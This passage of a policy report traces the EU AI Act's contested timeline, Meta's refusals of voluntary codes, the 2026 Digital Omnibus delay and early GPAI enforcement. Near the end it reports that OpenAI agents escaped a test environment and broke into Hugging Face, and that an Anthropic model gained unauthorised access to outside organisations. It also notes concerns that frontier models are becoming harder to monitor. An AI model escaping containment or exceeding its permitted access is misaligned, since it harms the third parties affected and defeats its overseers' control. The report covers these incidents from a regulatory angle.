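Meta had not joined the Commission's list by September 2026, but it signed a different EU code that summer. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy in Europe, announced that the company would sign the code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch presented this as a continuation of Meta's existing labelling work and warned against a confusing array of labels. PPC Land points out that a company can accept this code and reject the one for GPAI models without contradicting itself, because the two codes implement different parts of the Act.

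In the United States, Meta has also held out against a voluntary scheme that its rivals accepted. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to let the federal government examine their most capable models before release. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on reporting by the New York Times, reports that later that month Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were taking part. Both the federal reviews and the GPAI Code would have let outsiders test Meta's most advanced models, while the labelling code would not. Meta has not given this as its reason for holding out.

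Meta did join the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Meta was one of six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

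## The Commission's refusal to pause, and the partial delay of 2026

On 4 July 2025, the day after the executives published their letter, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Commission when it would decide whether to stop the clock on the AI Act. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". In the Reuters article *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, Foo (2025) described the answer as a dismissal of pressure from companies and several governments.

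Regnier's full answer, in the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), was softer. He ruled out a pause because the Act's dates were "legal deadlines" that Parliament and the member states had adopted and the Commission had to enforce. But the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would have to implement the Code, and was considering the end of the year. He also mentioned a simplification package due later in 2025 and a service desk to help companies comply.

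The legal deadlines were a good reason for companies to keep preparing, but not a reason to refuse the executives' request. The Commission cannot suspend a law by itself, but the executives had only asked it to propose an amendment. Regnier gave no reason for refusing to propose one. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed an amendment for the high-risk rules only.

While the Commission was refusing a general pause, one of its vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen, was openly considering a partial one. A second journalist at the briefing asked about an interview that Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had given to Politico that week. As the journalist summarised it, Virkkunen expected the standards for high-risk systems in August, said the Commission would decide then whether to stop the clock, and thought companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final.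 The journalist objected that the standards were not due until the summer of 2026. Regnier gave no date for them ("They will be ready when they will be ready") and did not deny that a decision was coming. The law firm Pinsent Masons also summarised the interview, and said the August decision would be about the high-risk rules.

### Pressure from governments

Several governments had wanted a delay before the executives wrote their letter. On 6 June 2025, ministers met in Luxembourg. Poland chaired the meeting, as it then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments vote on EU laws. Poland promoted a clock-stop for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Germany was open to an extension.

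Czechia went furthest and suggested a two-year delay for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, which is almost what the executives requested a month later. Spain supported simplification but not deregulation. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," said its minister, Oscar López, as quoted by Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*.

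Virkkunen told the same meeting that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late. But she also complained that the debate about delay had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided" into camps that were fighting each other. This would explain the mixed messages that followed.

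In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who wrote a 2024 report for the Commission on Europe's competitiveness, said the Commission should consider a pause because of unknown risks. The following week Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told a parliamentary committee that "there is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported both remarks. Volman did not rule out a partial delay. Asked about one, Volman said only that the Commission wanted the rules to work in practice, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*.

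The next day Virkkunen backed the original timetable, even though the Commission was considering a clock-stop proposal for November or December (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, also opposed a delay and warned against "rolling back on what we have achieved" (CADE Project, *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves*).

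Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, kept pushing for a pause. By October the standards bodies had missed their August deadline, and the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked what the point was of rules that companies could not comply with. She called a pause legitimate for that reason, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

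The United States was also applying pressure. In August President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies, and Euronews reported fears that the Commission would give in. This may have strengthened those who favoured a delay, but it does not explain well the delay the Commission chose, because that delay left out the GPAI duties, which fall most heavily on American developers.

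### From a conditional delay to fixed dates

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have started to apply after the Commission confirmed that standards or other adequate compliance tools were available, six months later for the Annex III rules and twelve months later for the Annex I rules. Even if the tools were not ready, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 December 2027 and the Annex I rules from 2 August 2028.

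Some businesses had asked the Commission for a delay of this kind that autumn. But companies could not plan around it. One selling CV-sorting software, for example, might have learned only six months ahead when its duties would begin. The Commission's confirmation would also have given lobbyists a new decision to try to influence.

On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted, with 569 members in favour, to replace what A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the Commission's "readiness-linked" mechanism with fixed dates. Hyperight's *EU’s “Digital Omnibus” Passes* says the fixed dates were meant to provide legal certainty and ensure that guidance would be ready before the rules applied. The final law kept those dates, which were the latest in the Commission's proposal, so companies got the longest delay the Commission had offered.

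Fixed dates make planning easier but don't get the standards finished. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The standards bodies would have had to finish the others by 2 December 2026 to give companies the year that Virkkunen had reportedly favoured. If the standards are very late again, companies will face the same problem in 2027 that the delay was meant to solve.

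Lawmakers were in a hurry because the Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they separated the AI amendments from the rest of the Commission's digital package, which also covers data protection and was still under negotiation. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law firm Cooley dates the final adoption to 29 June. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

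| Obligations | Original date | Date after a two-year pause | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 (no delay) |
| High-risk rules, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 (16 months later) |
| High-risk rules, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 (12 months later) |

The August 2029 date assumes that the pause would also have covered Annex I products. If so, the executives got two-thirds of the delay they wanted for Annex III, half for Annex I, and none for the GPAI duties.

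For some products the delay will last longer than the table suggests. According to Cooley, a company that has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the high-risk rules until its maker makes such a change. Much software will probably lose the exemption because it is updated often, but the exemption still gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

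### Criticism from both sides

The civil society groups that wrote to the Commission in July 2025 feared that any delay would lead to weaker rules. They were partly right. The 2026 law narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. The law also moves machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the EU's separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements.

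But lawmakers rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. A provider that decides its own Annex III system is not high-risk must still list it in a public EU database, a duty the Commission wanted to drop. Lawmakers restored a stricter limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias. They also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Most of the duties for hiring, credit scoring and other Annex III uses survived, so "deregulation" describes the changes to the scope of the product rules better than it describes the delay. Still, people who apply for jobs or loans will wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

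Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. Lawyers at White & Case agree in part, writing that the extension "does not materially reduce the work required".

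Whether the delay was a mistake depends on what was wrong with the Act. If companies could not comply because the standards were missing, they needed more time, and rewriting the Act would have made matters worse by forcing the standards bodies to redo some of their work. If the duties are too heavy, as Raposo thinks, the same argument will return in late 2027. The executives had wanted both more time and simpler rules, and the law mainly gave them more time.

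Parliament responded to both groups that the law helps companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. It said it had postponed the obligations "to prevent legal uncertainty". Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs and engineers that lawmakers were "pressing the pause button" on the Act and cutting bureaucracy, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*.

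The argument about legal certainty supports the choice of fixed dates, but the process created a good deal of uncertainty. For eight months after the Commission's proposal, companies could not be sure whether the Annex III rules would apply from August 2026. Because lawmakers removed that deadline only in the last week, careful companies had to spend money preparing for it, while those that gambled on a delay did not.

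### The GPAI duties stay in place

At least one lobbying paper from the 2026 negotiations proposed extending the delay to general-purpose models. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register and names no author, called for a pause of the full framework, including the GPAI duties and the transparency rules, until at least August 2028. The stated purpose was to allow a "competitiveness-driven review".

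For the GPAI duties, this went a year further than the executives' request and came much later. By the spring of 2026, model providers had been under these duties for more than half a year, so a pause would have suspended existing obligations just before the Commission could begin enforcing them. Providers also had the Code to work from by then. The final law left the GPAI duties and the enforcement date unchanged.

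The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then, but writes that the office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is the office's view, it is also using the Code to assess companies that refused to sign.

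Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a summary of their training data, a year after the requirement took effect for new models.

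The Commission did not send a request to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta was among five developers that did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them. It is therefore unclear whether Meta has faced additional questions because it refused to sign the Code.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

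The first companies publicly linked to an enforcement case had both signed the Code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

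Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. An unnamed Commission official agreed that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which quotes both, reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

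The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. It is less convincing as a reading of the existing rule, because the official's test depends on where the harm occurs, while the exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market. The Commission would have an easier case if it could show that the same security or risk-assessment weaknesses also affected models the two companies already sell in the EU, because the exemption does not cover those.

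According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Some campaigners thought questions were not enough. In an open letter the same month, three non-profit groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to have the AI Act and the Code fully enforced, using model evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, such as how much computing power they used, and wanted the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations itself.

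On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.
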